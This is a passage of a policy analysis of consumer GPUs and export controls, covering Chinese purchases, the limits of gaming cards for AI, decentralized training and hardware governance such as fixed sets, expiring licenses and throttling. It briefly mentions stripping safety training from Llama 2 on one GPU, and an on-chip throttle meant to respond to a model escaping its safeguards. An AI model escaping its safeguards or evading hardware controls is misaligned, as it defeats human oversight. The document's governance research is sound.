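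The largest reported figure is more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs bought by Chinese technology companies for AI in 2026. Industry insiders gave that figure to the Financial Times in October of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's summary, and said the purchases were mostly RTX Pro 6000Ds, RTX Pro 5000s and RTX 5090s. The first two are workstation cards, and the summary does not count them separately from gaming cards, so gaming cards could make up anything from a small share to a majority of the total.

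The figure comes from unnamed sources, but it fits other evidence about the shortage. China expected to have about 3.5 million domestic AI chips in 2026, while demand exceeded 5 million. IAPS had predicted that Chinese demand for consumer GPUs would depend largely on whether domestic chips were available. Buyers also like Nvidia's cards because most already use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and find Huawei's alternative harder to use.

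Tom's Hardware describes all these cards as compliant with American export controls. That is misleading for the RTX 5090, which an exporter can ship to China only under the NAC exception or with a license. Some RTX 5090s may have arrived that way, and others through smugglers. The V2 is missing from the list even though Nvidia designed it to comply. China had reportedly stopped importing it by then.

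### China's own block on the RTX 5090D V2

On May 19, 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had added Nvidia's 5090D V2 to a customs list of banned goods on May 15, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Beijing that day with President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* says the newspaper cited a document confirming the listing and two people with knowledge of the matter. This sourcing is strong, though readers cannot check it.

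Many later accounts add little because they repeat the Financial Times. For example, Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists the block as in force but says the government "reportedly" imposed it.

HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, offers some independent support. According to Mujtaba, it reported that Chinese customs had told logistics companies and board makers that the V2 would not receive import permits. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* adds that the block applied only to this model and surprised Nvidia. If customs notified companies directly, that would explain why the public had seen no announcement.

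Colorful contradicted this account at a trade show in early June, telling Mujtaba that no such decision had been made and that it was still making and selling the card. Colorful had a strong incentive to reassure its customers, but it would also have been among the first to hear from customs. Both accounts could be true if Colorful already had enough chips in the country to keep its factories running. Alternatively, officials may have reversed the decision or never fully applied it.

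The Chinese government did not explain why it blocked imports of the RTX 5090D V2. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* noted that customs had published no formal notice and that nobody had disclosed the legal basis. The most likely motive is to push companies toward Chinese chips. The Next Web reports that AI companies had been using the V2 in place of data center GPUs, and that Beijing had told its largest AI companies to stop buying several Nvidia products because Huawei and Cambricon now made chips that were just as good.

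HKEPC quoted a board maker who disagreed. He argued that blocking the V2 could not help Chinese AI chips because Nvidia had already limited the card's AI speed, so he guessed that the government found the downgraded card insulting. His argument is weak because the card was still fast enough to attract AI companies after Nvidia reduced its matrix arithmetic speed by 29 percent. Resentment may still have played a part.

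Gamers were at most a secondary concern. Asia Times called the block a setback for Chinese gamers and hobbyist AI developers, and Mujtaba noted that it left the RTX 5080 as the fastest gaming card officially on sale in China. No Chinese company made anything comparable.

The block followed earlier steps against Nvidia's workstation cards. Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025) reports that in September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Customs officers then began inspecting chip shipments for that card and the H20, according to Wccftech's *China Escalates Crackdown on NVIDIA AI Chips*. Yet a year later the RTX Pro 6000D was among the cards Chinese companies had bought in bulk, so either the government relaxed its orders or companies found ways around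 them.

### Telling the two governments' policies apart

China's intervention makes it hard to measure the effect of the American threshold. The V2 was on the market for only nine months before the reported block. For most of that time, Chinese officials were also discouraging companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, which may have pushed some of them toward the V2. Chinese policy might therefore explain any rise in V2 sales before May 2026, and a fall after that would not be evidence of what American policy did.

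Nvidia does not publish sales figures by model. The Next Web puts the V2 at a "low-single-digit percentage" of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. That seems too high, because Nvidia expected about $91 billion in revenue for the quarter, and earning even 1 percent of that would require selling more than 350,000 cards at the Chinese launch price.

Nvidia released a compliant card within months of each change in the rules, reduced the restricted specification barely more than required, and kept the Chinese price the same. It left memory unchanged when total processing performance (TPP) was the only limit, and cut memory bandwidth only after the government had apparently limited that too. Officials who rely on a threshold should expect a manufacturer to preserve any feature the threshold doesn't cover.

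Nvidia has since applied the same approach to a more expensive product, the RTX Pro 5500. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* describes it as a workstation card with as many cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 gigabytes of memory. American controls reportedly do not restrict it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, and Chinese orders total more than 6 million, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report published by The Indian Express as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

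The orders probably overstate demand, because buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. One source said Nvidia has told partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they requested, and another said the company could make no more than 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027. Even so, the orders contrast sharply with 2025, when Reuters reported that large Chinese companies had shown little interest in the similar RTX 6000D because they considered it too expensive and hoped Washington would allow better chips.

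Nvidia expects to begin commercial deliveries in early 2027, but it needs the cooperation of both governments. In October, a company spokesperson complained about American controls that still cover gaming products from nearly five years ago and about China's limits on American imports. UDN's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, a Taiwanese summary of the Financial Times report, quotes an executive at a large Chinese technology company who said regulators were asking firms whether they really needed the RTX Pro 5500. He expected the firms to say yes.

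## What consumer GPUs can and cannot do for AI

A gaming card is good at running a finished AI model and at fine-tuning one (adjusting it with a little further training), provided the model fits in the card's memory. It is much less suited to training a large model from scratch, because that takes thousands of cards and gaming cards exchange data slowly. Peak speed, which the American threshold measures, is a poor guide to how well a card does either kind of work. An RTX 5090 has 42 percent of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), yet it can answer questions more cheaply than an H100, though it is very poorly suited to training a frontier model.

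### Memory size

A card can run a model at full speed only if its own memory holds all the parameters. The space they need is easy to calculate:

Memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits reduces that to 35 gigabytes, which is still more than the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes. A model with 32 billion parameters fits because it needs only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits.

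The card also has to store intermediate results for every token in the conversation. For Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba (anyone can download its parameters), these take about 0.26 megabytes per token. A conversation of roughly 60,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, would fill the rest of the card's memory.

Many well-known open-weight models are too large for a consumer card's memory. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 16* (2026), a blog's ranking of models for home use, leaves out DeepSeek V4-Flash because it needs at least 33 gigabytes, and Llama 4 Scout because it needs 55 even at 4 bits per parameter. An owner can keep part of a model in the computer's main memory, but the card must then fetch that part through its expansion slot, which carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 1,792 from the card's own memory.

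### Memory bandwidth and the speed of answers

Since a card must read the model's parameters again for each token, its memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed for a single user:

Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 13.5 gigabytes. Its generation speed is limited to about 133 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 and 75 on an RTX 4090. Intelligibberish reports 30 to 40 tokens per second for Qwen 3.6 27B on an RTX 4090, which is about half the limit but still several times faster than most people read.

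This work uses very little of the card's arithmetic capacity. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so 133 tokens per second requires 7 trillion operations per second, compared with the RTX 5090's 16-bit peak of 419 trillion. A government could halve the card's TPP without noticeably slowing this work for a single user.

Some newer models ease the bandwidth limit with a mixture-of-experts design, which passes each token through only a small part of the network. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them per token. According to Intelligibberish, it runs at 100 to 120 tokens per second on an RTX 4090, three times as fast as the smaller 27B model. The card still has to hold all 35 billion parameters, so this design makes memory size matter more and bandwidth less.

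Doubleword's *Chasing Cheap Tokens* claims that consumer cards can process many users' requests together at half the cost of H100s if customers will wait longer for answers. For models too large for one card, Doubleword suggests giving each card a few of the model's layers and passing results from one card to the next, which doesn't require fast links.

Doubleword sells inference, but its claim is plausible. An RTX 5090 at its launch price of $1,999 supplied eight times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an H100 would at $30,000. At the $7,199 American resellers were asking in October 2026, it supplied about twice as much as the H100.

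### Fine-tuning

Ordinary training needs far more memory than inference. Besides the parameters, the card has to store a more precise copy of them, a correction for each one, and running averages that steady the process. The total is usually about 16 bytes per parameter, so an RTX 5090 can fully train a model of at most 2 billion parameters. Intermediate results also take up memory, which lowers that limit further.

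Fine-tuning can take much less memory than training all of a model's parameters. QLoRA, a method published in 2023, compresses the original parameters to 4 bits each, keeps them fixed, and trains a small set of additional ones. A 32-billion-parameter model then fits on a single RTX 5090. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take around five hours if the card reached half its rated speed for training.

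A performance threshold that leaves gaming cards on sale cannot prevent people from fine-tuning open-weight models for misuse. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat using only one GPU, and cards have improved since. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that malicious users could fine-tune and run models on consumer GPUs. They think the danger would be small as long as such users couldn't get the parameters of powerful models. That argument is reasonable for models whose parameters companies keep private, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose parameters are already public.

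### Links between cards

Training a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 112 gigabytes of memory. If eight RTX 5090s split the model evenly, each card holds 14 gigabytes. In every training step, each card must fetch the rest of the parameters twice and exchange corrections to them once. At 16 bits per value, each card sends and receives about 37 gigabytes per step.

The table shows how long the exchange takes over different links. The home internet speed is the typical upload speed given in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

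| Link | Gigabytes per second, each way | Time to exchange 37 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink between H100s | 450 | 0.08 seconds |
| RTX 5090's expansion slot | 64 | 0.6 seconds |
| 10-gigabit Ethernet | 1.25 | 29 seconds |
| Home internet (60 megabits per second) | 0.0075 | 82 minutes |

If each card processes 8,192 tokens per step, the arithmetic takes about 3.3 seconds at half the card's rated speed. Communication through the expansion slots inside one computer therefore adds fairly little time, especially since software can overlap it with calculation. If the cards are in separate machines joined by 10-gigabit Ethernet, they are idle about 90 percent of the time.

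A company building a large cluster could install the 400-gigabit network adapters that AI data centers use, which would cut the exchange to less than a second. That adds to the cost of each card but removes most of the handicap for a model of this size. Much larger models remain a problem because developers often have to split individual matrix multiplications among several chips, which must then exchange results at every layer. NVLink exists largely to handle those exchanges.

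Gaming cards have another disadvantage in training that TPP doesn't reflect. Developers usually multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits. Nvidia limits GeForce cards to half speed in this mode, so the RTX 5090 performs about 210 trillion operations per second, while the H100 runs at its full 990 trillion. The H100 is therefore 4.7 times as fast as the RTX 5090 in the mode most useful for training, but only 2.4 times as fast by TPP, which is based on each chip's fastest mode.

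### The IAPS simulation of a Chinese stockpile

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) studied what a determined Chinese buyer could achieve with gaming cards by 2035. The study evidently dates from 2024, since it treats BIS's budget request for fiscal year 2025 as pending and GPT-5 as OpenAI's next major model. IAPS simulated the buyer's purchases under three scenarios. It used published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing to estimate how well the cards would perform.

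| Scenario | How the buyer gets cards | How IAPS regards it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Imports them legally, in quantities small enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chip making mostly succeed and policy on consumer GPUs changes little |
| Massive investment | Spends heavily on legal imports and keeps broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would respond; useful as an upper bound |
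| Improved enforcement | Has less access to legal imports and must also smuggle | A test of what stricter policy could achieve |

Simulations suggested that a well-funded buyer could build a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or millions of consumer GPUs over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds.

IAPS found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data center GPUs and supplied three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that data center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Buyers of consumer GPUs would also have trouble with driver software, the shape of the cards and the lack of warranty support, though a substantial engineering effort could probably overcome these problems.

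Such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4. Within five years, it could train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not keep pace with the frontier and would probably amount to a fifth or less of the compute from AI chips made in China. IAPS expected Chinese demand for gaming cards to depend on domestic chip production and on how easily companies could smuggle data center chips or rent them abroad.

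### How the forecasts compare with events

If anything, IAPS's forecast of quantity looks low. Chinese companies reportedly bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards for AI in 2026. A market that supplied that many in a year could have supplied the stockpile that IAPS imagined being built over a decade, although these purchases don't directly test its simulation, which had only one buyer of consumer GPUs.

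The forecast that the stockpile would equal a fifth or less of China's domestic AI compute is harder to judge. A million cards equals 29 percent of the 3.5 million domestic AI chips that China expected to have in 2026. IAPS thought domestic chips would perform about as well as high-end gaming cards, in which case a single year's purchases would exceed a fifth. But Huawei's best chip has turned out to be much faster than a gaming card, so the cards' share of compute is probably well below their share of chips.

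The price advantage of consumer GPUs has shrunk. At launch, an RTX 5090 provided about six times as much TPP per dollar as an H100 priced at $30,000, the top of IAPS's price range. At $7,199, the RTX 5090 provides less than twice as much TPP per dollar, and it costs about a quarter as much as the H100 rather than a tenth. The H100 is now slightly better value when measured by speed in the usual training mode.

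Data center GPUs have also pulled ahead faster than IAPS expected. Nvidia's B300 has nearly 11 times the RTX 5090's peak speed in that mode and about 4.5 times its memory bandwidth. Neither ratio translates directly into training time, but a threefold gap now seems too low an estimate for the newest chips.

Smuggling probably supplied China with more compute than gaming cards did. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought in chips equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. A million RTX 5090s would equal about 420,000 H100s by TPP, or 210,000 by speed in the usual training mode. This comparison supports IAPS's view that demand for gaming cards depends on the alternatives, and suggests that the exemption for consumer GPUs was not the largest gap in the controls.

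None of the three scenarios included China itself restricting the cards, as it reportedly did with the RTX 5090D V2. That is a serious omission in a forecast to 2035, because Chinese policy can now reduce the stockpile as much as American policy can.

IAPS was probably right about what a large stockpile could train. A million RTX 5090s running 8-bit operations at 30 percent of their rated speed would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 40 percent of the figure Epoch AI calculates for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, one of the largest AI data centers in 2025. If the links between the cards caused no further loss, the cards could train GPT-4 in about two days. They could train a model requiring 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which Epoch AI considers feasible for a gigawatt data center, in about nine months.

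In theory, a million gaming cards therefore have enough computing power for near-frontier training. But someone would have to put them in one place, supply at least 575 megawatts to the cards alone, and buy a network that might cost as much as the cards did at launch. A project of that size would be as visible as any other large data center.

### Training over the internet

Owners of gaming cards could avoid building a data center by connecting their cards over the internet, but the most obvious way of doing this would be far too slow. Epoch AI calculates that if every participant sent a full set of corrections over a home connection after each step, a single update to a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take eight days. The whole training run would take 5,000 years.

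Researchers have made training over the internet practical by sending less data. In DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the combined changes. Its developers waited up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the data sent by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. Participants can also round each change to a few bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later.

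Efficiency falls as the number of participants grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as an ordinary data center to produce an equally good model.

Several companies have trained models in these ways. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the memory each participant needs for training, at 16 bytes per parameter.

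| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Memory per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 160 GB |
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | 40 billion | Between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ | 640 GB |
| Protocol Model 8B | Pluralis Research | 8 billion | Between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ | A fraction of the model |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, on its Templar network | 72 billion | About 5 × 10²³ | 1,150 GB |

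At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, finished since then, used roughly the same fraction of Grok 4's compute, and the frontier has advanced since Grok 4.

Most of these runs show that data center GPUs can train together over slow connections, but they provide little evidence about gaming cards. In INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B, each participant holds a complete copy of the model. A participant in Covenant-72B would need 36 RTX 5090s just to hold its copy, but a single server with eight of the largest data center GPUs is enough. Prime Intellect used servers full of H100s for INTELLECT-1.

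When Covenant-72B was trained, compression reduced the data in each exchange between participants 146-fold, according to Own Your Mind, which summarizes the developers' paper. A full set of changes to the model would shrink from 288 gigabytes to about 2, which takes half a minute to send at 500 megabits per second. Participants spent about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of calculation.

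Pluralis provides better evidence about consumer hardware, because it divides the model among the participants. Each needs enough memory for only a few layers, so a gaming card can join without limiting the size of the model. The participants must constantly pass results to one another, but Pluralis compresses those results by up to 100 times. It has used this method to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the table and, with volunteers, a 7.5-billion-parameter model. The method becomes more efficient with larger models, because widening the layers increases computation faster than communication. Nobody has yet shown that it works near frontier scale.

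Reinforcement learning may suit gaming cards even better. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the compute goes into generating attempts, which is inference. The cards generating them can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter less.

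Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, a version of an existing 32-billion-parameter model. At 8 bits per parameter, a model of that size fits on two RTX 5090s. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the parameters. If developers keep moving compute from initial training to reinforcement learning, gaming cards will be able to do more of the work. Prime Intellect nevertheless trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster.

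Specialists disagree about the main obstacle to frontier training over the internet. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher who has written for Epoch AI, considers it almost impossible on ordinary computers because connections are too slow and unreliable. Aarne and Petrie think that training very powerful models on large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible. Epoch AI expects better compression to keep solving the bandwidth problem but doubts that anyone will assemble enough chips.

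Funding levels support that doubt. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) estimates that startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends $145 million in less than two days.

Unpaid volunteers can supply a lot of computing power. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network this fast could complete a GPT-4-sized training run in 100 days. About 20,000 RTX 5090s could supply the same speed, so a popular volunteer project could plausibly match it.

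The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI estimates from past volunteer and cryptocurrency networks that existing networks could expand 30- to 3,000-fold, which could sustain the current growth for another three to six years. It concludes that even at that rate, internet training won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

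### How far one card trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released that July, answered 74 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent the previous December, when no publicly available model did better in Epoch AI's data.

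Developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the gap in everyday use may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* supports this concern. It finds that larger open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, which developers cannot train for.

Epoch AI has not repeated its estimate for a single card, but newer results are consistent with it. The blog Intelligibberish lists a score of 77.2 percent for Qwen 3.6 27B on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same score when it came out in September 2025, eight months before the blog's ranking. This is only one public test, and some of its problems may have been in the models' training data, so the real gap is probably closer to a year than to eight months.

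The largest open-weight models are nearer the frontier, although they need far more than one card. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had been four months behind on average since January. A later result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills such as hacking. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, in about 18 months. Adding the four-month gap would put models on one card nearly two years behind the frontier, much longer than Epoch AI estimates. Osman may be cautious, or large models may have skills that small ones are slow to acquire.

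### Why a threshold controls less each year

Even if hardware stopped improving, a card just below the American threshold could do more AI work every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, President Biden's former reporting threshold, would need about 8 × 10²² in four years. That is slightly more than INTELLECT-1 used, and a hundred RTX 5090s could perform that many operations in about three months, ignoring losses from the connections between them. The essay *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a higher estimate. At that rate, the same reduction would take less than two years.

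These extrapolations are uncertain. Researchers might find it harder to keep making the same efficiency gains, and training no longer accounts for all the compute a capability requires. Reasoning models produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference. But inference is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of test performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, partly because of better hardware and algorithms and partly because of economic forces.

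Aarne and Petrie argue that governments don't need to hold back a fixed capability, because developers with more compute will have stronger models that can help defend against weaker ones. That works only if defenders act on what they find before attackers do. In an October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Once a single gaming card can run a model with that capability, export controls on larger chips will do little to stop someone from using it.

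### The 2019 claim about ordinary processors

In 2019, some researchers hoped that software could also make other kinds of hardware useful for training. A group at Rice University reported that a program called SLIDE, running on an ordinary 44-core processor (CPU), trained a neural network 3.5 times as fast as Nvidia's V100, then a leading data center GPU. Later work with Intel increased the speedup to as much as seven times.

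SLIDE reduced computation by predicting which artificial neurons would respond to each input and calculating only those. This helped greatly in the group's tests because only a tiny part of the network mattered for each example. One test involved recommending products from a catalogue of about 670,000 items. Many other networks don't have this structure. Developers did not adopt SLIDE widely and kept training large language models on GPUs and similar chips.

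If a regulator had responded in 2019 by controlling every fast CPU, it would have burdened the whole computer industry because of a result that didn't generalize. Regulators should be similarly cautious about generalizing from the internet training runs, most of which used data center GPUs. CPUs did eventually reach the American thresholds, but that was because manufacturers added matrix units like those in GPUs. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server CPUs appeared to need at least advance notice to BIS before export to China.

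## Building limits on AI use into consumer GPUs

Officials could define a consumer GPU by its abilities, rather than interpret its marketing, if manufacturers built cards that played games at full speed but performed poorly on large AI projects. In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked the public for technical solutions that would stop chips covered by ECCN 3A090 from working together in large numbers to train powerful AI models. It raised the possibility of exempting chips that had these safeguards.

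*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND, discusses fixed sets, which limit how many chips can work together, and offline licensing, which limits how long a chip can run at full performance without new permission. It also examines how an attacker might defeat such mechanisms and how manufacturers could protect them.

### Limiting a chip to a fixed set of partners

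A fixed set is a group of chips that exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. It could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key that identifies it.
2. When the manufacturer assembles a set, each chip permanently records the identities of the others.
3. At startup, the chips check one another's identities and open their fast links only to recorded partners.
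4. All other data goes through a slower connection.

A slow connection between sets of GPUs restricts training far more than inference. A set of eight H100s has enough memory to run a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, and the slow connection would not hinder it, because a question and its answer are only a few kilobytes of text. But the same set would need more than 260 years to train GPT-4. To train it faster, the owner would have to add more sets, which would have to exchange updates to the whole model over the slow connection.

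A limit on how many GPUs can work together seems well suited to gaming cards because, as Sastry and colleagues note, players gain nothing from accumulating large numbers of GPUs. Nvidia's RTX 3090 had an NVLink connector for joining two cards, and few players missed it when Nvidia left it off the RTX 4090. Gaming cards could therefore be built so that they can't work with other GPUs at all.

A gaming card's only connection is the expansion slot, which also carries game data. The card can't distinguish game data from data sent by another card, because the computer's main processor relays both. To limit traffic between cards, the manufacturer would have to slow the slot for everything.

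A moderate cut to the slot's speed would do little to slow training. When eight RTX 5090s train a 7-billion-parameter model, each exchanges about 37 gigabytes per step. At half the slot's normal speed that takes 1.2 seconds, and software can run much of the exchange during the step's 3.3 seconds of arithmetic. Reviewers who tested the RTX 5090 with the slot at half speed found games only about 1 percent slower. A cut to 1 gigabyte per second would leave the cards idle more than 90 percent of the time in training, but games would stutter because they load scenery through the slot. A setting in between might slow training while keeping games acceptable to players, though a manufacturer would have to test it on many games.

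Training methods that send less data would weaken any such limit. DiLoCo is one such method, but each participant needs enough memory for the whole model, so a set of one gaming card could train only a small model. Pluralis's method is a more serious problem for fixed sets because it divides the model among participants.

### Licenses that expire

Offline licensing leaves the links alone and makes the chip's performance depend on a license that runs out:

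1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the manufacturer or a regulator with the chip's identity.
2. The manufacturer or regulator checks who has the chip and returns a digitally signed license for a certain amount of use. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old license.
3. The chip verifies the signature, runs at full performance and counts its use.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner installs a new license.

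The system is "offline" because the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing AI chips could support a basic version within a year if their firmware, the built-in software that controls them, were changed. The chips would need certain security features, which are already fairly common.

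The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024) prefers a dedicated security module on the chip. Its proposal would apply licenses mainly to data center chips, and only in a limited way to consumer GPUs if these came under export controls. One consumer GPU, the RTX 4090, had come under export controls two months before the proposal came out.

The extra circuits can be small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by James Petrie that scatters 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. A cheaper option is to reuse the counters that already track an H100's operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined attacker. Nvidia built the counters to help find faults, and firmware can access them.

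On a gaming card, the license could cover only the fastest matrix arithmetic. Nvidia slowed this arithmetic on the RTX 5090D with almost no effect on games, so most players would never need a license. People training models would quickly notice the limit. Generating text for one user takes so little arithmetic that someone running a finished model at home probably wouldn't notice it, whether they were chatting or planning a cyberattack.

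### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried selling gaming cards designed to slow down cryptocurrency mining. In early 2021, shops could not keep graphics cards in stock, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could earn by having computers repeat a particular calculation. When Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 that February, it said the card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally.

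Nvidia wanted to keep GeForce cards available to gamers. It also introduced a separate line of cards for miners, so it had a commercial reason to divide the market. It said the driver, the chip and the firmware would check one another to stop anyone from removing the limit.

Some owners were mining at full speed within three weeks. Nvidia introduced a stronger version of the limit in May 2021 and extended it to more of its cards. Miners had recovered about 70 percent of normal speed by that August and all of it by May 2022. In September 2022, Ethereum stopped using mining, which removed the main reason for the limit, and Nvidia left it off the next generation of cards.

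The miners defeated the limit on cards they already owned, with far fewer resources than a large AI company or a government has, which is a bad sign for any similar limit on AI. But the stronger version slowed them for a year, about half the time between generations of gaming cards, so a similar limit could still be useful where a delay is enough.

### Why AI is harder to single out

Ethereum mining was easier to limit than AI use in one respect, because every miner had to perform the same published calculation or the network would reject the result. AI developers, by contrast, can rearrange their programs as long as the model still works.

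Games also use neural networks now. Nvidia's DLSS software draws a game at low resolution and uses a neural network to fill in the missing detail. It can also generate whole frames between the ones the card draws. This work runs on the same matrix units as a language model, so a limit that detected neural networks and slowed them would slow games too. Nvidia would have little reason to want such a limit, since it advertises GeForce cards for AI.

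Software can sometimes recognize AI training from its pattern of activity. Ansari reports that classifiers using power consumption, network traffic and processor activity identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Users in those tests were not trying to hide their work, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against people who are. A classifier on a gaming card would also have less data, because it can't observe the rest of a cluster. Wrongly slowing the cards of even 1 percent of a million players would leave 10,000 people with a faulty product.

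*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests manufacturers could use hardware to enforce their own terms of service. Nvidia's driver license already forbids most data center use of GeForce cards, but enforcing that ban technically would require a way to recognize a data center. A limit on linking cards comes closest to doing this, because it depends on how many cards someone connects rather than what they calculate.

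### Slowing AI inside the chip

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways to slow AI while it is running. They were concerned with a different danger, a model that escapes its software safeguards, and wanted a less drastic response than shutting down the whole chip. Their method restricts access to on-chip memory, such as the L2 cache, a small, fast store shared by all the chip's processing units.

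They simulated an A100 running matrix calculations from three language models. The effect depended on whether the model was reading a prompt or writing an answer:

- Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of a prompt by up to 80 percent but hardly affected the writing of an answer.
- Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut the speed of writing by 80 percent but hardly affected reading.

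The added circuitry was tiny, with fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an A100.

These results show that a manufacturer could slow AI cheaply and treat two stages of inference differently, but they don't show that it could slow AI without also slowing games. Games use the L2 cache heavily too. Nvidia increased it from 6 megabytes on the RTX 3090 to 72 on the RTX 4090, partly so that games would depend less on the card's main memory. Ma and Forzani avoided slowing the arithmetic units because that would affect other programs more.

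The mechanism also needs a trigger. Ma and Forzani propose either a detector on the chip or a cryptographically signed order from a trusted authority, and leave the design of both to other researchers. They assume that an attacker can't alter the chip's circuits.

Other proposals are at a similarly early stage. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance on a scale from deployable to speculative, and placed on-chip metering and enforcement among the least mature. He classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. Cards that people already own would not be covered.

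### How location verification works

Location verification checks which country a chip is in without limiting its performance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The time this takes gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

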